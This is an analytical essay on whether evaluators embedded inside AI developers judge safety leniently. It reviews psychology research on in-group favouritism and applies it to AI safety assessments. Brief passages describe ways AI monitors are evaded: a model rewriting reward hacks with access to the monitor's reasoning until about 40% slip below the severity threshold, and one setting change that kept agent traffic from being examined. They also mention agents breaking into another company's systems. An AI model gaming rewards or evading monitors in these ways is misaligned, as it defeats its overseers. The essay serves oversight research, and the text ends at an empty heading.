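# Does embedding evaluators within AI developers bias their safety assessments?

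## What are embedded evaluators, and where could bias enter their work?

Embedded evaluators work for an outside body and assess an AI developer from within, with access like that of the developer's own staff. The developers, which include Anthropic and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Evaluators assess what harm those models could do and whether the company's safeguards would prevent it. They typically sit in the offices of the company (the host developer), run tests on its internal systems, read its records and question the engineers who built the safeguards.

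Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and meat inspectors have long placed staff inside the organisations they oversee, but the practice is new in AI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first case to March 2026, when an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its AI agents. People already disagree about how much access counts as "like that of staff". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November 2026 don't give them that much.

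A developer's own safety staff do much of the same testing and usually know the systems better than any visitor, but the developer pays them, promotes them and can dismiss them. An outside evaluator has a different employer and works from outside the developer, testing a model over the internet or reading whatever documents the developer sends. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The same organisation can do both outside and embedded work. METR lists among its work for 2026 pre-release tests of models, reviews of Anthropic's written risk reports and the three weeks inside Anthropic. "Embedded" therefore describes a person's role during one assessment, and the same person may have a different role a month later.

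### The points of judgement in an assessment

An evaluator might join a developer for three weeks to find out whether the developer's monitors would catch a misbehaving AI agent. The agents are models that write code and run commands on the developer's machines. The monitors are mostly other models, which read the record of what an agent did and flag anything suspicious.

An evaluator with three weeks cannot test everything and has to choose. Charnock and colleagues distinguish coverage (whether the agent's activity reaches the monitor at all), accuracy (whether the monitor detects harm in that activity) and escalation (whether a flag reaches somebody who acts on it). METR's pilot at Anthropic addressed most of the first two, and METR's published account mentions no test of escalation. Such a gap is expected in a short pilot and is not a sign of bias. But an evaluator who avoided testing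 escalation because the people running it were friendly and overworked would leave the same record. Bias is hardest to check for at this stage, because a test that was never run leaves no results to review.

Evaluators must also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means bringing out behaviour that a model is capable of but does not show unprompted, through better instructions, more tools or more attempts. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, advises evaluators to fit the effort to their purpose, which may be to measure the best a model can do or what it does in expected use. The choice can change the result a great deal. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic tested the monitor it uses on its models during training against known "reward hacks", tricks that earn a model a high score without doing the work. The monitor reliably caught about 90%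 of them. Anthropic then had a model rewrite the detected hacks over several rounds, with access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, and about 40% of the hacks tested fell below the threshold for severity. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically adversarial, and it may be, but an evaluator still has to judge which result describes the monitor, because measurement can't settle that question.

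Graders may disagree about the transcripts that the tests produce. Suppose an agent deletes a log file while freeing disk space, and the log happened to record a command that the agent had no permission to run. One grader might see this as a cover-up and another as housekeeping. Real evidence can also be ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers shared the evaluators' uncertainty. Scoring rules help, but only in cases their authors anticipated. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, notes that scoring methods can introduce unrecognised biases, and suggests better rubrics to reduce subjectivity.

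Evaluators must also judge how severe a problem is. They may all agree that a monitor has a gap and still disagree about how likely an agent is to find it, what the agent could do next, and whether another safeguard would step in. AI evaluators mostly cannot compare their results with a set limit, as a water inspector can with a lead reading, because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Near misses are particularly easy to dismiss. Charnock and colleagues expect pressure to leave a near miss out of a summary report because it did no harm, even where it exposed an important weakness.

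Last, the evaluator writes the conclusion. METR found during its pilot that changing a single setting caused Anthropic's system to mislabel an agent's traffic, which made the monitor much less likely to examine it. A writer could accurately describe this as "an agent can evade monitoring by changing one setting" or as "monitoring depends on correct labelling of traffic". The host developer usually reads the draft before publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, recommends letting developers correct factual errors without giving them undue influence over the conclusions. However, readers who see only the final text cannot tell whether a change corrected a mistake or softened a finding. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, both documents went through several revisions as the two sides exchanged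 drafts and evidence. For a later review, METR (2026) published the original and updated versions with an account of the differences, which at least lets readers see what changed.

Small concessions at these five points compound. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a slightly indulgent evaluator lets a tenth of the serious problems drop out at each point. Only about 59% (0.9⁵) would reach the reader at full strength, even if each decision looked reasonable. Even a weak bias is therefore worth looking for.

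Some findings leave less room for bias than others. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. A second person can reproduce a fact such as "We changed this setting and the monitor stopped seeing the traffic". A conclusion such as "The remaining risk is low" is analysis, and rests on a long chain of inferences that readers often cannot follow because some of the facts are secret. An evaluator's sympathies can influence which facts the evaluator looks for, but have far more room to influence the analysis.

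### Leniency and three things that resemble it

Leniency here means a tendency to judge the same evidence as less serious than an impartial evaluator would. A mild report alone doesn't show leniency, because it can have other causes.

Leniency differs from ordinary error because it depends on the evaluator's relationship with the company. An evaluator who misreads transcripts at random will overrate some dangers and underrate others, and the mistakes roughly cancel over many cases. An insensitive test can make every result too reassuring, but it does so regardless of the evaluator's ties to the company.

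Lack of access can also lead to mild reports. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR and Redwood Research investigated a summer 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which AI agents had broken into another company's systems, they could not query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly. An evaluator with such gaps must either mark the developer down for them or make a best guess. Shlegeris argues that best guesses reward a company for hiding bad news, while low marks for silence let the company tell its staff that the evaluator doesn't know what is going on. An evaluator who makes a best guess may therefore be too lenient even without any sympathy for the developer.

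The third is the host developer's power to redact. In the November 2026 assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers, though METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. Redaction happens after evaluators have reached their conclusions, so restoring the missing passages would recover any harsh findings among them but would not correct a judgment that was already too lenient. After METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the group had taken out and said that none of it affected the conclusions or the tone. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to decide what a published report says, and hosts to have only a narrow right to remove sensitive details. This editorial control would protect findings that evaluators want to publish, but not those they have already persuaded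 themselves to drop.

The cleanest way to isolate leniency is therefore to give the same material to people with and without ties to the company and compare their ratings. Published AI assessments almost never allow that comparison, because usually only one team sees the evidence.

### Four routes to leniency

The simplest way bias could enter is through group membership itself. People sort themselves and others into an in-group, which they belong to, and out-groups, which they don't. An evaluator with a company badge, a company laptop and access to the team's message channels may start to see the developer's staff as "us" and give their work the benefit of the doubt. This could happen on the first morning, before any friendships have formed.

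A familiarity effect is leniency that grows with time spent among the people under assessment. For example, after months of shared lunches, an evaluator might know that the engineer who built a faulty monitor is careful and was short of staff, and find it unpleasant to call the result negligent. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may have incentives to soften findings if they develop close relationships with a developer's staff, and that long-term proximity could threaten their independence.

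Most writing on auditors focuses on bias from money and career prospects. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) defines evaluator capture as the risk that arises when an evaluator's revenue depends on the companies it evaluates, and compares this to the credit-rating agencies that, before 2008, took their fees from the issuers they rated. Even when the company pays no fee, an individual evaluator can have a stake if they hope to work there later.

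The last way bias could enter is through the order in which an evaluator hears things. An evaluator who first learns about a weakness from the team responsible for it, along with the team's reasons for thinking it minor, starts from that account and has to find reasons to reject it. This can affect even a reviewer who feels no loyalty to the company. In the sabotage review, for instance, METR's reviewers worked from drafts of Anthropic's argument and then asked for further evidence. Any review of a written safety case begins in roughly that way.

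Embedding most directly affects membership, because evaluators work as insiders, and familiarity, because they see the developer's staff every day. Whether embedding biases evaluators depends mainly on those two factors. Payment and framing can also affect evaluators who work remotely. A consultant who tests a model remotely for a fee has the full financial conflict of interest, and a remote reviewer can hear the developer's framing first.

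A remedy for one source of bias may not address another. Rotation, the replacement of evaluators after a fixed time, interrupts friendships with the developer's staff, but each new evaluator is still treated as a member of staff from the first day. Independent funding means the developer no longer pays the evaluator, but it doesn't affect friendships. A cooling-off period, during which evaluators may not take a job with a company they have assessed or with its competitors, addresses little besides career hopes. To reduce the influence of the team's framing, an evaluator can study the raw transcripts before hearing the team's explanation, or a colleague who never heard it can grade them again. Membership is harder to address, because the access that makes embedding useful also makes the evaluator look and feel like a member of staff. Blinding, which means withholding information such as whose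 model is being judged, could help in principle, but an evaluator working in Anthropic's offices would almost certainly know whose model it is.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors distinguish two senses of independence. Evaluators are independent in fact if their ties to the company do not influence their judgement. They are independent in appearance if a reasonable person who knew about all those ties would have no reason to doubt their judgement. Outsiders can directly check only independence in appearance, so professional rules rely on it. For example, American audit firms must describe in writing every relationship that people may reasonably think affects their independence.

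AI evaluators have begun to adopt similar language. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, covers funding and relationships that could affect the group's findings or appear to. Transluce discloses that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue as donations from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, and nothing from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could meet those conditions and still have close personal relationships with the company's engineers.

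Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably force such people to withdraw. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that framing evaluators as "embedded" assessors already creates a risk of capture. These are good reasons to doubt evaluators' independence in appearance, but they do not establish that anyone graded a transcript too leniently. An evaluator with close friends at a company may judge it harshly to prove a point, and one with no disclosable ties may go easy on it without noticing.

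### Measuring the size of a bias

Assessing independence in fact requires measurement. Many of the relevant experiments report their results as an effect size called d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average.

Suppose a large number of outside evaluators and a large number of embedded evaluators rate the same incident for severity from 0 to 10. The outsiders average 6.0 and the embedded evaluators 5.4, and in both groups the standard deviation is 2. Then

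d = (6.0 − 5.4) / 2 = 0.3.

By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this one is fairly small. The two groups overlap heavily. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly picked outsider gives a higher rating than a randomly picked embedded evaluator about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. But the effect can still matter a good deal. For example, if any rating above 7 sends the incident to the company's board, about 31% of the outsiders would send it there, compared with only about 21% of the embedded evaluators.

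Because d has no units, it can be used to compare an experiment that used a ten-point scale with one that used dollars. It also depends on how spread out the scores are. If a strict rubric had reduced the standard deviation to 1, the same gap of 0.6 points would have doubled d to 0.6, even though the embedded evaluators were no more lenient.

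## Do people favour a group they were put in at random?

Since about 1970, psychologists have studied group membership by sorting strangers into arbitrary groups and then letting them hand out money. They call these minimal groups because the members have no contact, history or shared interest. If people favour even a group like that, membership alone could bias an embedded evaluator.

### The original experiments

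*The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research* (Otten, 2016) reports that the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues planned to start with groups that had nothing that might cause favouritism, then add one feature at a time until favouritism appeared, but it appeared at the first step. Tajfel, Billig, Bundy and Flament published the result in 1971 as *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*.

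*Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes experiments with 14- and 15-year-olds. Participants either guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then privately told each participant which group he or she belonged to, supposedly based on those answers. In fact, they had assigned the groups at random. Participants never learned who else was in either group.

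Each participant then worked alone through a booklet, dividing real money between two other people identified only by code number and group. Participants could never award money to themselves, so self-interest cannot explain their choices, as Brown (2011) points out in *Social Categorization and Prejudice*.

Every page of the booklet showed a matrix with two rows of numbers. The participant picked one column, and the two people received the two amounts in it. In one matrix that Brown reproduces, the Klee member's row runs from 18 down to 5 and the Kandinsky member's row from 5 up to 18, so every column adds up to 23. Someone who wanted to be fair would choose 12 and 11, in either order. More than seven in ten participants favoured their own group, and the average choice lay between the 14/9 and 13/10 columns, a little under a third of the way from an even split to the most one-sided column.

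A second matrix made favouritism expensive. It had thirteen columns, and these are five of them as a member of the Kandinsky group would have seen them:

| Own group's member | Other group's member | Total | Own group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 |
| 16 | 19 | 35 | −3 |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| 12 | 11 | 23 | +1 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | +6 |

The top row gives both people the most points, but the average choice was between 13/13 and 12/11. A participant who picked 12/11 gave a fellow Kandinsky member 7 points fewer than the top row would have, and the Klee member 14 fewer, but put the Kandinsky member one point ahead.

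A preference for equality could explain much of that sacrifice, since 13/13 is the only even split on offer. The experimenters could check this because each matrix appeared at least twice, the second time with the groups swapped. Someone who cares only about equality chooses 13/13 both times, whereas someone who wants the in-group ahead moves towards 25/19 when the in-group has the row that goes up to 25. Tajfel and Turner (1979) reviewed several such experiments in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* and concluded that fairness had a real influence, but that participants cared more about their group's lead than about how much it received. They also found that participants chose columns with smaller totals for two out-group members than for two in-group members, although choosing larger totals would have taken nothing from the in-group.

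In the experiments with paintings, people might have favoured fellow admirers of Klee because they shared a taste. Billig and Tajfel ruled this out in 1973 by telling participants that the groups were random. Participants still favoured their own group. In the same study, a random group label affected the payments more than a shared preference with no mention of groups.

In the recent paper *Group bias and discrimination*, Ramsey argues that even a coin toss gives people something in common, the same result. He and Eliane Deschrijver therefore dropped the groups and told participants only whether their own arbitrary result matched another person's. With 238 British participants in each experiment, the bias was much like the bias in classic group experiments. In a simpler task with 75 participants per experiment, people gave 43.1% more money to someone who matched them than to someone who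 didn't. Ramsey does not conclude that groups are unimportant, but if he is right, an evaluator might warm to an engineer over some trivial thing they share, even if they didn't work for the same company.

### How large and how general the effect is

The best overall figures come from *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014), a meta-analysis of many studies. People cooperated more with in-group than with out-group members, with an effect size of d = 0.32. The effect was smaller (d = 0.19) when group members did not depend on one another, as in the dictator game, where one person divides a sum and the other receives a share. It was larger (d = 0.42) when they did, as in a social dilemma, where everyone gains if all contribute but each person is tempted to hold back. The studies include natural groups as well as artificial ones, so these figures don't measure the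 minimal group effect alone.

The made-up incident ratings from the previous section can illustrate the size of these effects. In that example, 31% of outside evaluators rated an incident above 7 and so sent it to the board. If embedded evaluators were more lenient by d = 0.19, about 25% of them would send it, and at d = 0.42 about 18% would. Nobody has shown that generosity with money converts into leniency about incidents at this rate, but effects of this size would be worth worrying about if they carried over.

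Balliet and colleagues also found that the gap came from extra kindness to the in-group rather than hostility to the out-group. An embedded evaluator with this bias would therefore go easy on the host developer, but would not necessarily be harsher on its competitors than other evaluators are.

People vary widely in how much they favour their own group, and a sizeable share of participants in these experiments divide the money fairly. The evaluation teams that developers let in are tiny, sometimes a single person, so a given assessment may contain no group bias or considerably more than the average.

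Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reviewed 84 experiments from 64 articles to find out what strengthens the effect. They scored each experiment 1 if the added factor increased discrimination, 0 if it didn't and 0.5 if the evidence was mixed, and averaged the scores. Making people more conscious of their group, or more attached to it, scored highest, at 0.80 across 15 studies. Reminding them of a norm such as loyalty or competition scored 0.63. Differences in status between the groups scored 0.47, with many contradictory results. The scores reflect how often a factor increased discrimination, not by how much, and a small study counts as much as a large one.

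People who chose their group discriminated more than people whom the experimenter assigned to one, and evaluators generally choose to be embedded. In two studies, making people feel uncertain with a confusing film or an insoluble puzzle also increased discrimination, and AI evaluators face a lot of uncertainty. But prompting people to think about equality reduced the bias, and two studies found no significant bias when there were three groups instead of two.

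Telling people that their group is meaningless only partly reduces their bias. Scientific American's *In-Group Favoritism Is Difficult to Change* describes an experiment in which a machine assigned children to a colour group. The experimenter then said that the lab had run out of that colour and moved them to the other group. The children's bias fell on two of three measures. An evaluator who remembers that their placement with a developer is temporary may be less biased, but probably not free of bias.

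Most of this research used Western students. Of the 64 articles that Pechar and Kranton reviewed, 59 had lead authors in North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand. Yang, Schulz and colleagues (2024) planned a much broader test in *Large-scale cross-societal examination of real-and minimal-group biases*, a registered report, which means a journal reviews the plan before the data are collected. According to the Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008* page, they planned to recruit more than 200 people in each of more than 50 nations and compare favouritism towards a minimal group with favouritism towards a first cousin and a compatriot. In the project description, they predicted that people in every society would favour their minimal group, though to varying degrees. A chapter by Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues that covers research from 2025 still describes the study as aiming to find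 this out, so it is not yet evidence that the effect is universal.

Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, tracked people's eye movements by webcam while they made decisions. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that favouritism appeared in all 20 countries, and that its strength varied with how individualistic a society was and how effective its government was. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Western students, although their figures may not hold elsewhere.

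### Identity or expected favours

Psychologists disagree about why people favour a group they were put in at random, and the two main explanations lead to different predictions about an evaluator who joins a company for three weeks.

Tajfel and Turner explained this favouritism by social identity. People draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, and they want that self-image to be good, so they look for ways in which their own group comes out ahead. In the experiments, money was the only way to do that. The theory applies only if people see the membership as part of who they are, and being classed as members by others isn't enough. They must also be in a situation that prompts them to compare their group with another, and the other group must seem worth comparing with.

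On this account, an evaluator who spends three weeks at Anthropic but keeps thinking of herself as a METR person has little reason to be lenient. If she comes to think of Anthropic's safety team as "us", she should be most lenient when comparing its monitors with those of a rival such as OpenAI. She should also be lenient in ratings that nobody at the company will see, because her motive is her own self-image.

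The rival explanation is expected reciprocity, in which people treat members of their group well because they expect similar treatment from someone in it later. This predicts favouritism when both sides know who belongs to which group and favours can be returned. An embedded evaluator can expect quite a lot in return. During the three weeks she needs the host's engineers to grant permissions and explain odd results, and her organisation would probably like another invitation. If expected reciprocity drives leniency, evaluators should be less lenient when their ratings are confidential or when they will never deal with the company again.

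Several findings support the reciprocity explanation. It predicts the rise from 0.19 to 0.42 when people depend on one another. Balliet and colleagues also found stronger favouritism when both parties knew each other's group than when only one did. In an experiment by Yamagishi and Mifune, cited by Pechar and Kranton, the bias disappeared when the recipient didn't know the giver's group.

But reciprocity doesn't easily explain the remaining 0.19 in situations where the recipient can give nothing back. Nor does it easily explain the results of an experiment by Turner, in which participants divided rewards between themselves and an anonymous person. They kept relatively less for themselves when that person was in their group. Gagnon and Bourhis found that people whose own outcome did not depend on their group discriminated as much as people whose outcome did.

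*Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* (Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues, 2016) cites recent work suggesting that the two influences cannot be separated. Embedding also combines them, since the evaluator joins the group and becomes dependent on it at the same time, so the 0.42 is probably a better guide than the 0.19, if either is a guide. A developer and an evaluation group could still test for the influence of expected favours by having embedded evaluators grade a random half of a set of transcripts in confidence and the other half under their own names, for the host's engineers to read. Milder grades in the named half would suggest that expected favours were influencing the evaluators, and the remedy would then be confidentiality.

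### Were the participants just obliging the experimenter?

Critics have argued since the 1970s that the experiments measure obedience. In their view, a teenager who is told almost nothing except the group labels concludes that the experimenter wants him to use them, and does so. Psychologists call cues about what the experimenter wants "demand characteristics".

Tajfel and Turner gave two replies to the objection that participants were only doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. First, only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis when questioned afterwards, and those few did not always act on it. Second, a hint about groups could just as well suggest splitting the money evenly, or cooperating to get as much as possible from the experimenter. If everybody takes it as a cue to compete, that also needs explaining.

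Berkowitz (1994), in *Evidence that Subjects' Expectancies Confound Intergroup Bias in Tajfel's Minimal Group Paradigm*, tested the objection directly. In varying order, participants divided money to confirm what they thought the hypothesis was, to refute it, and as they liked. The amounts they gave when trying to confirm the hypothesis correlated with the favouritism they showed when free to choose. Blank (2004), in *Conversation Logic Effects in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reports that half of Berkowitz's participants said the group labels on the matrices had revealed the hypothesis.

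Blank points out that participants may have used the labels afterwards as an excuse for what they had done. His own, milder theory was that people use the labels because they assume an experimenter wouldn't mention something irrelevant. In 1997 he gave some participants a memory task that supplied another reason for the labels, and their favouritism disappeared. The theory's prediction failed in two later experiments but received some support in a third, and he concluded that such effects exist but are weak.

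Brew, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Do Demand Characteristics Contribute to Minimal Ingroup Preferences?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 160 children. One condition assigned children to groups, and the other kept every cue that might hint at the desired answer but left out the groups. Children showed bias on only one of three measures when they had groups, and they showed none on that measure when they did not. This counts against the objection that such cues produce the bias, though it also shows how easily the effect can fail to appear. The result also differs from Ramsey's, in which adults showed a bias without any groups, possibly because his participants had a match or mismatch to go on.

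Participants' tendency to do what they think the experimenter wants probably inflates some of the classic results, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. Even if it did, it would still be a concern for embedded evaluators, because people who give the person in charge the result they hope for might do the same in an office where everyone hopes the monitor works.

### How embedding differs from a minimal group

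The experiments remove nearly everything that people normally use to decide who deserves what. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of famous findings in social psychology, lists merit, need and prior contact among the missing information, and argues that norms outside the laboratory restrain open partiality. An evaluator has transcripts, test results and a professional reputation to consider. The main differences do not all push in the same direction:

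- Evaluators meet the people they assess. Members of a minimal group never do. When Durrheim and colleagues let participants interact repeatedly, favouritism rose or fell over time depending on how the groups stood towards each other at the start. Contact could therefore make an evaluator more lenient or less so, and the minimal group experiments can't settle which.

- Evaluators have a professional role. Participants who divided money had no standard to apply and no duty to anyone, whereas an evaluator's job is to find faults. If a reminder about equality can reduce favouritism in the laboratory, a professional norm of impartiality may do so too. A company culture that prizes loyalty to the team could have the opposite effect.

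- Evaluators have to account for their conclusions. Nobody asked Tajfel's participants to defend a column. But accountability is not a reliable cure. In a study by Dobbs and Crano that Pechar and Kranton describe, having to justify the payments reduced discrimination among members of high-status groups and increased it among members of low-status ones. It may also matter who is asking. An evaluator who must explain a harsh finding to the host's engineers on Monday, and to the public some months later, is accountable to both, and the engineers come first.

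- Evaluators already belong to another organisation. Brown discusses the theory that when two memberships cut across each other, as they do for a METR employee at Anthropic, the biases they produce should weaken or cancel. That would favour short placements and frequent contact with the home organisation. The cancelling works only if the second membership really divides the two sides, though, and many evaluators and safety engineers move in the same social circles.

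- Evaluators mostly hand out bad news. Otten reports that minimal groups reliably produce favouritism when people distribute rewards or praise, and that the effect is no longer reliable when they distribute punishments or unflattering descriptions. Pechar and Kranton found the studies on this point divided. If Otten is right, group membership alone might make an evaluator too generous in writing "this safeguard works well" and have little effect on the severity rating of a known failure.

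The tasks also differ. Participants who gave the other group less money did not misjudge any fact, because neither recipient had earned anything, whereas an evaluator who underrates an incident has misjudged evidence. The experiments closest to the evaluator's task are those in which people rate a group's work.

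## Does group membership change how people judge a group's work?

Some experiments on group favouritism asked people to rate products, personality traits or misbehaviour instead of dividing money.

### Rating work that other people made

In the classic experiment, published in 1964, Ferguson and Kelley had pairs of groups make things in the same room, without telling them to compete, and then asked for ratings of both groups' products. People tended to rate their own group's product higher. Members who had sat out while the rest of their group worked also overrated its product, so pride in one's own effort cannot be the whole explanation. An embedded evaluator is in a similar position, because she joins the team for a while but didn't build its monitor. In 1986, Hinkle and Schopler reviewed later experiments on how people rate in-group and out-group performance and described the same tendency.

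Those products had no correct score, so people could rate them generously out of loyalty without believing anything false. The same is true of personality ratings in minimal groups. Dunham, Baron and Carey (2011) cite evidence that people in such groups rate their own group's traits more favourably, and a 1992 meta-analysis that found a moderate in-group preference overall. But these participants know almost nothing about the strangers they rate and have to guess, while an evaluator with 200 transcripts has much more evidence.

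Bias can also affect how people word a judgement. A psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, describes research in which people described their own group's virtues in general terms ("we are generous") but its failings as one member's actions on one occasion. An embedded evaluator could similarly make a problem sound isolated by writing "one setting mislabelled one agent's traffic" where an outsider would write "the monitoring is unreliable".

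### Taking sides after 45 seconds

People may start to side with a group before anyone tells them they belong to it. Greenwald, Pickrell and Farnham found this by accident in *Implicit Partisanship* (2002) while trying to measure the minimal group effect. Participants in the control condition, who had no group, preferred whichever team's names they had learned first.

In the main experiments, students saw the first names of eight people on two invented teams, Purple and Gold, and then spent 45 seconds memorising the four names on one team. Next they used two keys to sort names and words that appeared on a screen. The team they had studied shared a key with words such as "me" and "mine" for half the students, and with words such as "them" and "other" for the rest. Faster responses suggest that the things sharing a key are more closely linked in a person's mind.

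The analysis of the first experiment included 156 students. They took 736 milliseconds on average to respond when the team whose names they had memorised was paired with "me", and 871 when it was paired with "them" (d = 1.29). When the words were about winning and losing, students associated that team more easily with winning (d = 0.79). In two further experiments, the effects of memorising names ranged from 1.46 to 1.94. Showing students the other team's names ten extra times did not cancel the effect, so familiarity alone is unlikely to explain it.

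These effects are very large, but the measure is indirect, and participants did not judge any work. In a pilot with 24 students, those who had imagined being on a team did not report liking it any more when asked directly. The pilot was too small to rule out a modest effect. Still, a preference that appears as millisecond differences in response time may not affect a written severity rating.

*Exploring Implicit Partisanship* (Pinter and Greenwald, 2004) tested how easily the effect could be eliminated. It was just as strong when the two teams were cooperating. It also appeared when students memorised the names of cars from one of two invented companies and then imagined working for that company (d = 2.45 for the link with "me"). It shrank only when the names conflicted with an existing loyalty. University of Washington students memorised names from a team representing either their own university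 or its rival, Washington State, and the link with "me" was d = 1.52 for the home team and 0.47 for the rival.

Pechar and Kranton describe how the same two researchers later compared several ways to create minimal groups. Memorising members' names produced more bias than the other methods across a range of measures, although all the methods worked equally well when participants only divided money.

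An embedded evaluator spends much of her first morning learning the names of people and systems. If these results carry over, she may feel some attachment to the host developer before she gets to know anyone there. A remote evaluator who studies the same names could feel it too, though probably with less to reinforce it. Loyalty to her own organisation might offer some protection, as it did for the Washington students, but METR and Anthropic are not rivals in the way two neighbouring universities are.

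In *Reducing intergroup bias*, Gaertner et al. (1989) led some members of two groups to think of everyone present as one group. This reduced bias between the groups, mainly because people came to like the former outsiders more. That helps when the groups need to cooperate, but when one group is there to assess the other, it could make the assessors like the people they are assessing more.

### Praise and fault-finding

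If Otten is right that favouritism becomes unreliable when people hand out bad news, safety evaluators have less to worry about.

*Positive-Negative Asymmetry in Social Discrimination* (Buhl, 1999) combined 52 results on favouritism in newly created groups, and 26 that directly compared positive with negative scales. Favouritism was weaker, but still present, when people rated bad qualities or distributed something unpleasant. The reduction was especially large when people divided resources. Evaluators rate things rather than divide resources, so looking for flaws probably reduces their favouritism less than experiments on dividing resources would suggest.

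Even the existence of this asymmetry is in some doubt. Pechar and Kranton found less agreement among studies about the effect of outcome type than about any other factor they scored (0.42 across 13 studies). One study found the asymmetry only after group members had met and talked, while another found that it disappeared once they did. Buhl found that it was especially large when minority-group members made the decisions. However, a 1996 study that Pechar and Kranton describe found that minority members favoured their own group as much when allocating punishments as when allocating rewards. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues also regard the findings as inconsistent.

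If the asymmetry is real, a team might reduce favouritism by asking its evaluators "How serious is the gap in this monitor?" before "How well does this monitor work?" Nobody has shown this with safety evaluators, but changing the order would take no extra work.

### When people are harder on their own group

In some experiments, however, people judge a badly behaved member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who behaves the same way, which is called the black sheep effect. Marques and colleagues reported in 1988 that Belgian students rated likeable Belgian students above likeable North African students, but unlikeable Belgians below unlikeable North Africans. Lewis and Sherman (2010) explain that a bad member threatens the group's image and therefore the judge's self-image, and that condemning that member helps protect both.

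Bettencourt et al. (2015) tested this idea on much more evidence, 1,153 effect sizes from 201 studies. In each study, people judged individuals from information such as a CV, a court record or an account of job performance. The researchers compared ratings of in-group members and outsiders who were described by the same information. When the information was bad and the person described had broken the in-group's norms, people rated in-group members well below outsiders (d = −0.61). When the information was neutral, ambiguous or mixed, people rated in-group members slightly above outsiders if the person described had kept to the norms (d = 0.20) and far below if the person had not (d = −0.72). In the other cases, group membership made little difference on average.

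In the made-up incident from earlier, 31% of outside evaluators would send the incident to the board. If embedded evaluators were more lenient by 0.20, about 24% would send it. If they were harsher by 0.61, about 54% would. These percentages are not forecasts, because the studies mostly measured how much people liked someone or what traits they saw in them. But they show how much could depend on whether an evaluator sees an incident as a breach of the group's norms.

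How harshly an embedded evaluator judges a team therefore depends largely on which norms she has in mind. If a team switches off a monitor to meet a deadline and tells nobody, safety staff would probably see that as a betrayal, and an embedded evaluator who identifies with them might judge it more harshly than an outsider would. But if a team releases a model with a known gap in its monitoring because every team there does so, it has broken no local norm, and the black sheep effect would not counteract leniency. An evaluator is likely to see fewer breaches as she comes to accept more of the developer's habits as normal.

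The harshness is also directed at a person, whereas a safety assessment is mostly about systems and the organisation that runs them. An evaluator might conclude that one engineer was careless and pay too little attention to why one person was able to disable a monitor. If people condemn a black sheep to protect the group's reputation, a report that is harsh on an individual may be lenient on the company.

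It is also unclear how far the effect extends beyond questionnaires. In *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants*, Rullo, Presaghi and Livi (2015) put 52 students into minimal groups and had them play a competitive game in which some players behaved aggressively. The students rated an aggressor from their own group more harshly than one from the other group, but did not show the same pattern in how they retaliated. An evaluator might likewise disapprove of what a team did and still not emphasize it in her report.

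The most recent test casts some doubt on the usual explanation, that people judge rule-breakers in their own group harshly to defend the group's image. *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19* (Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter, 2026) reports two studies in which people judged members of their own group who broke pandemic rules more harshly than members who followed them. The studies found no evidence that social identity or the level of threat affected these judgements, although both should matter if the usual explanation is right. Almost anyone would judge rule-breakers more harshly than rule-followers, so showing that people are harder on their own group would require a comparison with outsiders who broke the same rules.

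Attachment to a group can also lead people to criticise it. Liang et al. (2021), in *Intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions*, cite a study by Packer in which people who identified strongly with a group were willing to criticise it when they thought its norms were harming it. An evaluator who believes in the host company's stated safety mission could be among the company's toughest critics if she thinks it is failing at that mission.

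### Whose criticism people accept

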